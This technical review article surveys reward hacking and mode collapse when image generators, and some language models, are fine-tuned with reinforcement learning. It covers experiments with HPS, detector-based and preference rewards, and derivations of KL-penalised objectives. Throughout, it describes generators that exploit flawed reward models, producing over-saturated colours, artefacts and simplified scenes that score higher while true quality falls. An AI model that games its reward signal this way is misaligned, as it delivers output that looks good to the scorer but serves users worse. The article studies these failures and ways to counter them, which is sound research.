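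One illustration uses scores that follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and raises the probability of an output scoring above a threshold t to 1/t^0.8. At t = 1,000, about one output in 250 scores above the threshold, the average score rises by about 6, and the KL divergence is 0.06. At t = 1,000,000, only 16 outputs in a million do, but the average rises by about 24 and the KL divergence is 0.0005. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of outputs would raise the average by 2.9, with a KL divergence of 2.3.

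Nearly all of this generator's outputs look as they did before training, and the reward comes from a few absurd ones. If true quality has a light tail, the average quality of its outputs ends up no higher than the reference model's. Raising the penalty weight β does not help, because the penalised objective has no upper limit for any β.

Training may not find such a generator, because policy gradients can reinforce only outputs that the generator samples, and the reference model in this example scores above a million about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models for language. The larger one's scores on text from an ordinary chat model looked roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was extremely improbable. Producing it 1% of the time would raise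 the average score by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13.

A bounded reward rules out this failure. HPS, the human preference score that many image generators train on, is a cosine similarity between two embeddings, so it cannot exceed 1. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain most hacking of image rewards.

Errors that depend on quality are a better candidate. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how little it takes. True quality again has mean 0 and variance 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average get an error with variance 4, and all other outputs get exactly the score they deserve. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet if we keep outputs that score above 1, their true quality averages 0.74, and if we keep those above 3, it averages only 0.34. Outputs that deserve a 3 are rare, and middling outputs with a lucky error are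 much more common. (The paper gives 0 as the limit for ever higher thresholds. The limit is actually 1, since the better outputs in the middling range need less luck, but the decline is real.)

Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why language models in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues got worse when trained too long on a reward model. Testing whether it also explains hacking in image generators requires looking at which images the reward models score incorrectly.

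### What happens under different image rewards

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro on several rewards separately and tracked eight automatic scores during training. Janus-Pro is an open model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens. One reward was HPS. Another came from Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the objects in the prompt appear in the image. A third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The table covers the one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro.

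| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Look of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Detector score, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours |
| Grounding DINO | Detector score | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both training rewards, moderately | No clear decline | Still over-saturated |

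Three of the eight scores, including PickScore, showed no consistent rise under any reward. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 for HPS because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

Each distortion depends on what the reward measures. People often like colourful pictures, so a model of their preferences scores colourful images higher, and the generator can add colour more easily than it can improve a composition. A detector finds a large object on a plain background more easily than a small one in a crowded street, so a generator can raise a detector-based reward by simplifying the scene.

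Artefacts appeared in images under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models detect these artefacts, the team collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from a single prompt, and people had judged only one of the two images to be free of artefacts. A reward model got one point for giving the clean image the higher score and half a point for a tie.

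| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

With 202 pairs, guessing would score between about 0.43 and 0.57 most of the time, so HPS and DeQA did no better than guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA, an automatic measure of image quality, did worse, so training a generator on them may reward some artefacts. The detector and ORM usually gave both images in a pair the same score. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three times in four. Training on either one therefore does little to reward or discourage artefacts.

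These results fit the idea that errors depend on quality, because the reward models fail on a whole class of bad images. They don't show that training made the images worse overall. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades images, training the smaller Janus-Pro on HPS raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same training lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 while raising the aesthetic grade from 0.55 to 0.65. By this measure, only the larger model hacked the reward. Its images were more realistic before training, so perhaps they had less room to improve and more realism to lose.

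### Does backpropagation make hacking worse?

Several researchers suspect that generators hack a reward model more easily when they are trained by backpropagating through it, as in ReFL and DRaFT, than when they are trained with policy gradients. Backpropagation provides a gradient for every pixel, so a generator can learn patterns that it would almost never produce by chance.

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods on the same 1.5 million prompts, using ImageReward, a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons. Human raters then compared images made from 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison. The ranks below are out of five because the test also included two methods that train on generated images selected or weighted by reward.

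| Method | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank | Hours to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.17 | 5.78 | – | – |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 | 6.9 |
| DRaFT | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 | 12.1 |

ReFL reached by far the highest reward, yet people ranked it second to last. Its images, like DRaFT's, had too much detail and high-frequency noise. Because ReFL's reward was so much higher, its poor rank might reflect the amount of optimisation rather than the method. DRaFT is a better test of the method because it ended with almost the same reward as the policy gradient, and people still liked its images less. This suggests that backpropagation reduces image quality more for the same gain in reward.

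The evidence is thin, though. Zhang and colleagues developed the winning method, and part of its advantage may come from the original image-modelling loss, which they added to its objective to limit over-optimisation. The generator is also old by now.

Training with policy gradients can also lead to reward hacking quickly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train the open image model FLUX.1-dev on HPS. The score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on the same generator. Flow-GRPO raised HPS from 0.310 to 0.367, but the GenEval score for correct objects and positions fell from 0.66 to 0.52. With SRPO, which backpropagates through the reward, GenEval fell only to 0.62.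 However, SRPO trained for 20 steps, compared with 300 for Flow-GRPO, and its final HPS was lower than the untrained model's.

It is also unclear whether backpropagation is faster than policy-gradient training. DRaFT learned much faster than DDPO in its developers' test, but in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DRaFT took about 4,000 steps to converge and the policy gradient took about 1,000, though DRaFT needed fewer hours. Whether backpropagation loses more quality in reaching the same score is still an open question. A good test would give every method the same regularisation, stop each one at several fixed reward levels, and have people compare the images at each level.

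### Sharp peaks in the reward

If pixel gradients do cause extra hacking, the shape of the reward function could explain it. Image classifiers have a well-known weakness to adversarial examples, images with changes too small to see that alter the classifier's answer completely. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, argue that reward models have the same weakness. The score has narrow peaks, where a tiny change to the image raises it a lot, and backpropagation leads the generator up them. They measure sharpness as the average drop from an image's score to the lowest score nearby:

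S = E[ r(x) − min r(x + ε) ], with ‖ε‖ < ρ

Here ε is a small change to the image x, and ρ limits its size. Finding the exact minimum would be slow, so the method takes a single step from x in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS with DRaFT and tracked sharpness alongside scores from two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated negatively with both scores, at −0.80 and −0.67 respectively. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that drift steadily over one training run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

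The proposed repair gives more direct evidence. It trains the generator on the lowest score in the neighbourhood instead of the score of the image itself:

maximise E[ r( x(θ + ε_θ) + δ, c ) ]

x(θ) is the image that the generator makes with weights θ. The shift δ moves the finished image by a distance ρ in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, and ε_θ does the same to the weights. In each update, the method generates an image, computes both shifts, and takes the training gradient at the shifted point. A narrow peak has little effect there, because the shift has already moved the image off it. The reward model needs no retraining.

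The clearest gain came with AlignProp, another method that backpropagates through the reward. On prompts from the HPS benchmark, ordinary AlignProp raised HPS from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21. With the flattened reward, HPS reached 32.0 and PickScore 21.53. ReFL gained less, with its PickScore going from 21.96 to 22.13. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, ordinary ReFL barely lowered PickScore, from 22.40 to 22.37, so flattening had little to correct, and PickScore with it was 22.41. In a small study, 17 people preferred images from the flattened reward to those from ordinary training in 57% to 68% of comparisons.

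Flattening therefore seems to help methods that backpropagate. It also raised the training reward, so part of the benefit may come from better optimisation. Kim and Sim leave policy gradients for later work. Flattening is also unlikely to fix over-saturation, because a reward model that favours vivid colour does so over a broad range of images, and a shift too small to change an image's appearance stays within that range.

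### A reward for artefacts

Hong and colleagues tackle a fault that lies outside the reward altogether. Their ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score:

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

An automatic procedure improves the question given to the vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images and without retraining the model. It finds images that the model misclassifies with the current question, has a language model analyse the errors and rewrite the question, and keeps the versions that best predict the labels. The original question was a single line about unrealistic artefacts. An optimised version covers lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate surreal elements.

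ArtifactReward scored 0.80 on the 202 pairs, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward. Hong and colleagues do not state whether the images used to improve the question were separate from the test pairs, so 0.80 may be too high. The training results don't depend on those pairs. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58, and the larger one's from 0.47 to 0.66. Adding it to each of the other rewards also raised realism.

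Aesthetic grades, however, fell from 0.61 to 0.55 in the smaller model and from 0.65 to 0.58 in the larger. Some of this drop may be a correction, if exaggerated colour had inflated the earlier grades. GPT-4o gave all of these grades, and the paper reports no human comparison of the trained generators.

The approach needs little data, and a developer could repeat it for another fault with another 200 images, but someone has to notice the fault first. ArtifactReward also ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and long training against it would favour whatever artefacts it misses. A developer who relies on it would need to keep checking the images by eye and update the question as new faults appear.

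### Several rewards at once

Averaging several reward models can reduce error. If four models score the same quality with independent errors of variance 1, the error in their average has variance 0.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 samples then has a true quality of about 2.9, instead of 2.3 with one model.

Combining reward models helps only with errors that the models don't share. HPS and Grounding DINO make different mistakes about colour and composition, and Hong and colleagues got steadier results from training on both than on either alone. Neither reliably penalises merged limbs, so those artefacts remained. Wang and colleagues had similar results on UniGenBench, their benchmark for how well images follow detailed prompts. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3 before training, 58.8 after training on HPS, and 61.8 after training on HPS plus CLIP similarity. Adding CLIP similarity restored prompt-following,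 but the images still showed signs of hacking.

An ensemble also needs weights, and the best weights are hard to guess. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, object to weighted sums for a further reason. Prompts differ in how high their images can score, which the team confirmed by scoring 50 images for each of 20 prompts. A usual loss has the form

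L(x) = C − Σₖ wₖ·Rₖ(x)

where Rₖ is the k-th reward, wₖ its weight, and C a constant that stands for the highest achievable total. Ba and colleagues blame hacking on the use of one C for all prompts. But C disappears when one takes the gradient, so its value has no effect on training with this loss. The stronger version of their point is that the loss never stops pushing. Once a prompt's images are about as good as they can get, any further increase in score has to come from error.

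Their method gives each prompt a target that it can reach. Before training, the generator makes 50 images for the prompt, and each image gets a vector of scores from four reward models. The Pareto frontier consists of the images that no other image beats, where beating means scoring at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Training then moves the scores of new, worse images toward this frontier. Optimal transport decides which image should move toward which point, by choosing the matching γ with the lowest total cost:

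minimise Σ γₘⱼ · ‖R(xₘ) − R(yⱼ)‖²

γₘⱼ is the share of image xₘ that the plan assigns to frontier point yⱼ, and R(·) is the vector of scores. The generator learns by backpropagating this cost through the reward models.

The method also removes unreliable rewards. GPT-4o inspects samples at intervals during training. When it detects early signs of hacking, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues on only two newer models, ICT and HP, and the targets come from better-scoring images in the current batch. On two sets of human preferences, ICT and HP each predicted people's choices about 88% of the time, compared with 60% for CLIP similarity and 73% for HPS.

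The team measured how often an image beat its counterpart from the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, on several rewards at once. With their method, 48% of images improved on both ICT and HP, compared with 36% for the best baseline. On all four rewards, the figures were 17% and 14%. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the new method to the base model 76% of the time and to a tuned weighted sum of all four rewards 80% of the time.

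The new method beat a generator trained on HP alone only 61% of the time. That generator was the strongest baseline in the study, ahead of every combination that included the weaker rewards, so choosing a good reward model may matter more than combining several. Some of the evidence about which reward models are good, however, comes from a dataset that the same group built, along with ICT.

A frontier does not remove the selection effect either. Its points are the highest-scoring of 50 images, so some are there because of errors in the reward models. Training the generator toward these images does limited harm because the reference model produced them. In the later phase, the targets come from the generator being trained, so this safeguard no longer applies.

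### Comparing images within a group

Wang and colleagues argue that a root cause of hacking is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can turn a small error in nearly equal scores into a large update. They call the result an "illusory advantage". In their experiments, HPS scores varied less within groups than scores from UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that scores images, and training on HPS led to visible damage sooner.

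Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces each image's score with its win rate against the other images in its group:

wᵢ = (number of images in the group that image i beats) / (G − 1)

A vision-language model compares every pair of images and picks the better one. GRPO then computes advantages from the win rates as usual. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so dividing by their standard deviation amplifies errors less. That cannot be the whole explanation, because if eight images are equally good, the model's arbitrary choices still produce unequal win rates, and normalisation still turns these into full-sized advantages.

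Win rates limit how much an extreme image can gain. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones has an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary GRPO. If win rates are used instead and the ranking is consistent, the top image has an advantage of 1.53 whatever its margin, so a heavily over-saturated picture gains no more than one that is slightly more vivid than the rest.

The team tested the change of format separately from the change of judge. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward's scores, the images drifted toward an unnaturally dark style. Turning the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift but raised the UniGenBench result only from 63.6 to 64.3. Using the pairwise judge raised it to 69.5. So the format appears to account for much of the stability, and the judge for most of the improvement in following prompts. The evidence on stability comes mainly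 from looking at samples.

The method tolerated some noise in the judge's choices. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered the UniGenBench result from 69.5 to 67.9. The method also adds a manageable amount of computing time for small groups. In a timing test, computing rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of 16, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size.

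Random reversals are a mild test, however, because they favour no particular kind of image. If the judge always picks the darker of two good images, darker images win in every group and the generator's images get darker with each round. Using win rates slows this drift but doesn't limit how far it goes.

### Correcting the reward's direction

D²-Align, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, tries to cancel such a bias inside the reward model. It starts from the fact that HPS compares two embeddings, one of the image and one of the prompt:

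r(x, c) = cos(e_img, e_text)

HPS tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. The team noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's score, because the prompt's embedding then pointed somewhere else. Hand-picked words are a crude tool, so D²-Align learns a vector b that shifts the embedding directly. It first forms two versions of the prompt's embedding, each scaled to length 1:

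e₊ = normalise(e_text + b)

e₋ = normalise(e_text − b)

It then goes beyond the first version, in the direction away from the second:

ẽ = e₋ + ω·(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

The corrected reward is cos(e_img, ẽ), where ẽ equals e_text + 2b, ignoring scaling. The correction therefore roughly adds 2·(e_img · b) to the original reward. This term favours images whose embeddings point along b, whatever the prompt.

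Training has two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed for 3,000 steps while b changes to maximise the corrected reward on the generator's images. In the second, b stays fixed and the generator trains by backpropagation on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

The first stage uses no over-optimised images and no human judgements beyond those already in HPS, so nothing in it identifies a bias. The vector that maximises the score of the untrained generator's images should point toward what those images have in common. The added term would then reward the generator for staying near its original output, much as a KL penalty does. This reading follows from the published equations, but Chen and colleagues describe b as a correction of the reward model's bias.

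Their results for FLUX.1-dev partly support it. Every method in the table trained on HPS alone, and the last row is DanceGRPO with the learned vector added and no other settings changed.

| Generator | HPS | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.315 | 0.663 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 1.703 | 0.283 | 0.517 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 1.664 | 0.293 | 0.522 |
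| D²-Align | 0.343 | 1.771 | 0.323 | 0.636 |
| DanceGRPO with the vector | 0.319 | 1.677 | 0.311 | 0.641 |

D²-Align raised HPS less than the GRPO methods did, but it did better on every other measure in the table. Twenty people compared images from five generators for 100 prompts and picked D²-Align's as the best overall 48% of the time, against 20% by chance. This is good evidence that people liked the images, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the GRPO generators had trained for 300 steps and D²-Align for 20.

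The DanceGRPO experiment is a fairer test of the vector. The vector prevented most of the damage but also removed most of the HPS gain, leaving the generator close to the untrained one on all four measures. A stronger KL penalty might have done the same. But the vector did more than limit how far the generator moved. Ordinary DanceGRPO covered a narrower range of artistic styles than the untrained model on DivGenBench, the team's own diversity benchmark, and adding the vector made the range wider than the untrained model's.

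The method also needs a reward model that compares an image's embedding with a prompt's, as HPS and CLIP do. A vision-language model that answers questions about an image provides no equivalent vector to shift.

### What a better reward model cannot fix

Some loss of variety comes from errors in the reward. If HPS overrates glossy pictures, training on it makes drawings and low-key photographs glossy too, and a more accurate reward would preserve more of them. The improvement in style coverage with D²-Align's vector suggests that this part of the problem can be fixed.

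These fixes do not reward variety itself. ArtifactReward and D²-Align still score one image at a time. In the Pareto method, an image that reaches the frontier no longer contributes to the loss, even if it repeats another one. In Pref-GRPO, two copies of a good image both beat the weaker images in their group, so both can have a positive advantage.

Suppose that, for a certain prompt, people prefer watercolours to photographs by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and that a reward model with no errors scores them accordingly. Training on those scores still makes photographs rarer, although most viewers would be happy to see some of each. How rare they become depends on the training objective, particularly on how it weighs a small difference in reward against the penalty for departing from the reference model.

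## Why maximising expected reward narrows the output distribution

If every watercolour scores 0.1 points higher than every photograph and training maximises only the average score, the best possible generator makes no photographs. With a KL penalty, it still makes some. If the reference model made both equally often, photographs make up 27% of outputs when the penalty weight β is 0.1, but only about one output in 22,000 when β is 0.01.

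### The optimum without a penalty

For a single prompt, write r(x) for the reward and p(x) for the generator. The average score is

E[r(x)] = Σ p(x)·r(x)

Expected reward is the average of the outputs' scores, weighted by their probabilities. It can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if every output with nonzero probability has it. If a single output x* scores highest, the best distribution gives x* a probability of 1. For images, which are continuous, this distribution is an infinitely narrow spike at x*.

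Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the objective becomes

∫ p(x)·[r(x) − λ] dx + λ

An output that scores below λ lowers the integral, so it should get no probability, while one that scores above λ should get unlimited probability. So λ must equal the top score, and then only outputs with that score keep any probability. The paper titles the lemma "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the lemma proves mode collapse, because it also holds for a reward that scores every picture correctly.

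If several outputs tie for the top score, any division of the probability among them is optimal. Ties hardly matter for rewards such as HPS or PickScore, whose real-valued scores almost never coincide exactly, but they matter a great deal for pass/fail rewards. For example, thousands of different images may contain the three red apples a prompt asks for, and all of them get the same score. Jena and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the reward has no flat top.

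The lemma applies to each prompt separately, so a fully collapsed generator would still draw different pictures for different prompts. It also assumes that the generator can represent any distribution, whereas real training changes a limited set of weights. Jena and colleagues saw severe collapse even when they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA, or low-rank adaptation), although this limit might be expected to protect some variety.

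### Faulty rewards or a faulty objective

Clark and colleagues attributed their generator's collapse to deficiencies in the reward, but Jena and colleagues reject this explanation and blame the decision to maximise an expected reward at all.

One of the experiments by Clark and colleagues supports their critics. They tried to stop the collapse with dropout, which disables a random part of the reward model at each evaluation, so that the generator never faced quite the same scorer twice. Even with a dropout rate of 0.95, the images collapsed. Jena and colleagues explain why. If u stands for the random choice of what to disable, the generator maximises

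E over x and u of [r_u(x)] = E over x of [r̃(x)], where r̃(x) is the average of r_u(x) over u

Averaging over the randomness gives another fixed reward, r̃, which has its own maximum. The same is true of an ensemble of reward models with fixed weights, or of a more accurate reward model. Each may change which picture scores highest, but the expected reward is still linear in the probabilities assigned to the pictures, so always producing a single highest-scoring picture is optimal.

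Jena and colleagues are right that a reward that scores one output at a time can't make a varied distribution the only optimum. It can at most score many outputs equally, which leaves the generator free to vary. But faulty rewards, such as HPS with its bias toward glossy pictures, do cause some loss of variety. The lemma also doesn't cover rewards that depend on several outputs, such as the bonus Clark and colleagues added for dissimilarity between images in the same batch. That bonus made the images more varied but lowered the aesthetic score.

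### The target distribution under a KL penalty

Written out in full, the standard objective with a KL penalty is

J(p) = Σ p(x)·[ r(x) − β·log p(x) + β·log p_ref(x) ]

The reward r(x) is the same as β·log e^(r(x)/β), so all three terms fit into one logarithm:

J(p) = −β · Σ p(x)·log( p(x) / [ p_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β) ] )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantity in square brackets doesn't sum to 1 over all outputs. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

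p*(x) = p_ref(x)·e^(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*)

Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at p = p*. Training with a KL penalty amounts to fitting the generator to this target distribution.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor e^(r(x)/β) is the evidence about each output, and p* is the posterior. They object to plain reward maximisation because it turns a language model into a degenerate distribution, which they say the penalty avoids. Their reading also shows that the penalty stops helping when β is too small. At β = 0.1, the evidence factor is e^(r(x)) raised to the tenth power, as if the same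 evidence had been observed ten times. At β = 0.001, the exponent is a thousand, and the evidence outweighs almost any prior.

Z is hard to compute, but it cancels when one compares two outputs a and b:

log[ p*(a) / p*(b) ] = log[ p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) ] + [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β

### Three outputs and three penalty weights

Suppose the generator can make only three outputs. The table gives their probabilities in the target distribution.

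| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Target, β = 1 | 59.4% | 29.7% | 10.9% |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.2% |
| Target, β = 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

Training changes almost nothing at β = 1 but removes nearly all variety at β = 0.01. With that loss of variety, the average reward rises from 0.81 to 0.90.

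*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) derives three consequences from the log-ratio formula, and the table illustrates all of them. One is that small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution is e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the gap in reward. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value the paper describes as commonly used, the higher-reward output is about 10⁴³ times as likely.

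Only the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β matters, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. A penalty that is strong for a reward between 0 and 1 is weak for one between 0 and 100. Using a KL penalty, Jena and colleagues found that SDXL made good images with a weight of 10, while the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the penalty much weaker against small reward gaps. If half of a group scores 3.00 and half scores 3.02, the division turns a gap of 0.02 into a gap of 2. At β = 0.1, two equally common outputs with those scores would then move toward a ratio of about half a billion to one, instead of 1.2 to one. Training would not end at exactly that ratio, because the standard deviation changes as the mix of outputs does.

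The formula also implies that outputs with equal rewards keep the same ratio as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. In the table, output 1 is twice as common as output 2 in every row. The same property resolves the ties in the unpenalised case. As β approaches zero, the target keeps only the top-scoring outputs, in the same proportions as in the reference model.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a route to collapse because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. If the reference model produces one answer a thousand times as often as another equally good one, so does the target distribution. Their complaint about the result is fair, but training didn't cause the imbalance. With a pass/fail reward, the optimum is as varied as the reference model's passing outputs. If raters also favour typical outputs, the more common answer earns a higher reward and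 its share of the outputs grows.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β decides which output is more common. Output b becomes as common as output a when

r(b) − r(a) = β·[ log p_ref(a) − log p_ref(b) ]

In the table, output 3 overtakes output 2 when β falls below 0.091, and overtakes output 1 below 0.056. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and two groups of good ones. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula puts the switch at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the higher-reward group became the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted. At β = 0.01, the formula makes that group about ten billion times as likely as the other.

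The penalty's weight, β, therefore has to be low enough to get rid of bad outputs but high enough to keep good ones that score slightly below the best. Suppose bad outputs score 0.5 below the best, good ones differ among themselves by up to 0.1, and the reference model produces all of them equally often. A β that makes the bad outputs 1,000 times rarer than the best also makes the lowest-scoring good ones about four times rarer (the fifth root of 1,000), which is tolerable. If the good outputs differ by up to 0.25 instead, the lowest-scoring ones become about 32 times rarer.

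### When most people prefer one style

The same arithmetic applies to disagreements about taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer style A to style B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model makes both styles equally often, the ratio in the target is

p*(A) / p*(B) = e^(log 1.5 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1, the odds of A are 1.5, so A gets 60% of outputs, the same as its share of people. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A gets 98%. At β = 0.01, even a 51% majority becomes 98% of outputs. This happens even though the reward model predicts the split between people exactly.

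*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO both amplify majority preferences in this way, by several orders of magnitude. DPO derives its loss from the same penalised objective, so it has the same target. The analysis splits the KL penalty into two parts:

−KL(p ‖ p_ref) = H(p) + E[log p_ref(x)]

H(p) is the generator's entropy, so this term rewards variety. The other term rewards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. A single β scales both terms, so a developer who lowers it to weaken the pull toward the reference model also weakens the reward for variety.

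*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the generator virtually ignores minority preferences. The paper focuses mainly on a different cause, the reference model. The target distribution matches people's preferences when β = 1 and the reference model is uniform, but real reference models are far from uniform. If 60% of people prefer A to B but the reference model produces A only 10% of the time, A makes up 14% of the target distribution at β = 1. If the reference model produces A 90% of the time, A makes up 93%. Stopping training early doesn't remove this bias, because the target distribution itself contains it.

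Xiao and colleagues tested how unevenly reference models distribute probability by generating two answers to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The models often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. This imbalance is weaker evidence of ignored opinions than it seems, because long texts are much less probable than short ones, as the paper acknowledges. Many different texts can also express the same minority opinion, and all of them would have to become rare for it to disappear.

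Their proposed objective drops the reference model and keeps only the entropy:

maximise E[ r(x) − log p(x) ]

Maximising reward plus an entropy term gives a target distribution proportional to e^(r(x)), which reproduces the Bradley-Terry preferences exactly. In practice, OPT-1.3B stopped writing readable text when trained this way. Its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural text looks to a language model, was 2,344, against about 7 with the usual KL penalty. This is probably because almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model's scores for them are unreliable. An image generator would face the same problem, since almost all possible arrays of pixels are noise. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers that the reference model considers reasonably likely. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the divergence between the generator's preferences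 and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 would be an exact match.

Whether producing style A 98% of the time is a failure depends on why 60% of raters preferred it. If people's tastes differ, two in five of them are getting the style they like less. If everyone would prefer A on careful inspection, and 40% of the raters were careless, 98% is much closer to what people want than 60%. Neither the comparisons alone nor the training objective distinguishes the two cases.

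Variation in scores within a style also affects its target share. That share depends on the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's outputs in the style, and the highest-scoring outputs contribute most to this average. Suppose the reference model uses two styles equally often, and their scores are normally distributed with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the ratio of their target shares is e^((0.2² − 0.1²) / (2 × 0.1²)) = e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the more variable style gets 82% of outputs. Errors in the reward model also add variation, so training can favour a style just because the reward model scores it less reliably.

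### Reversing the KL divergence

A common explanation of mode collapse is that the standard penalty is a reverse KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q), where p is the distribution being fitted. Reverse KL has a reputation for being mode-seeking, and forward KL, KL(q ‖ p), for covering all the modes. Switching to forward KL might therefore seem the natural way to preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple. Fitting a single bell curve to data with two humps puts the curve on one hump under the reverse divergence, and stretches it over both humps and the empty space between them under the forward divergence. A flexible distribution with two humps can match the data exactly, which makes both divergences zero. Large generative models are much closer to the flexible case.

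The intuition also confuses the penalty with the target. The generator is not trying to match the reference model but to trade closeness to it against reward, and reversing the penalty changes the result of that trade. With a forward penalty, β·KL(p_ref ‖ p), the optimum is

p_fwd(x) = β·p_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. (This holds if the reference model can already produce some of the highest-scoring outputs.) The denominator is smallest for the best outputs, so they still gain the most. Applied to the three outputs from before, the formula gives output 3 these shares:

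| β | Reverse penalty (standard) | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 99.1% |

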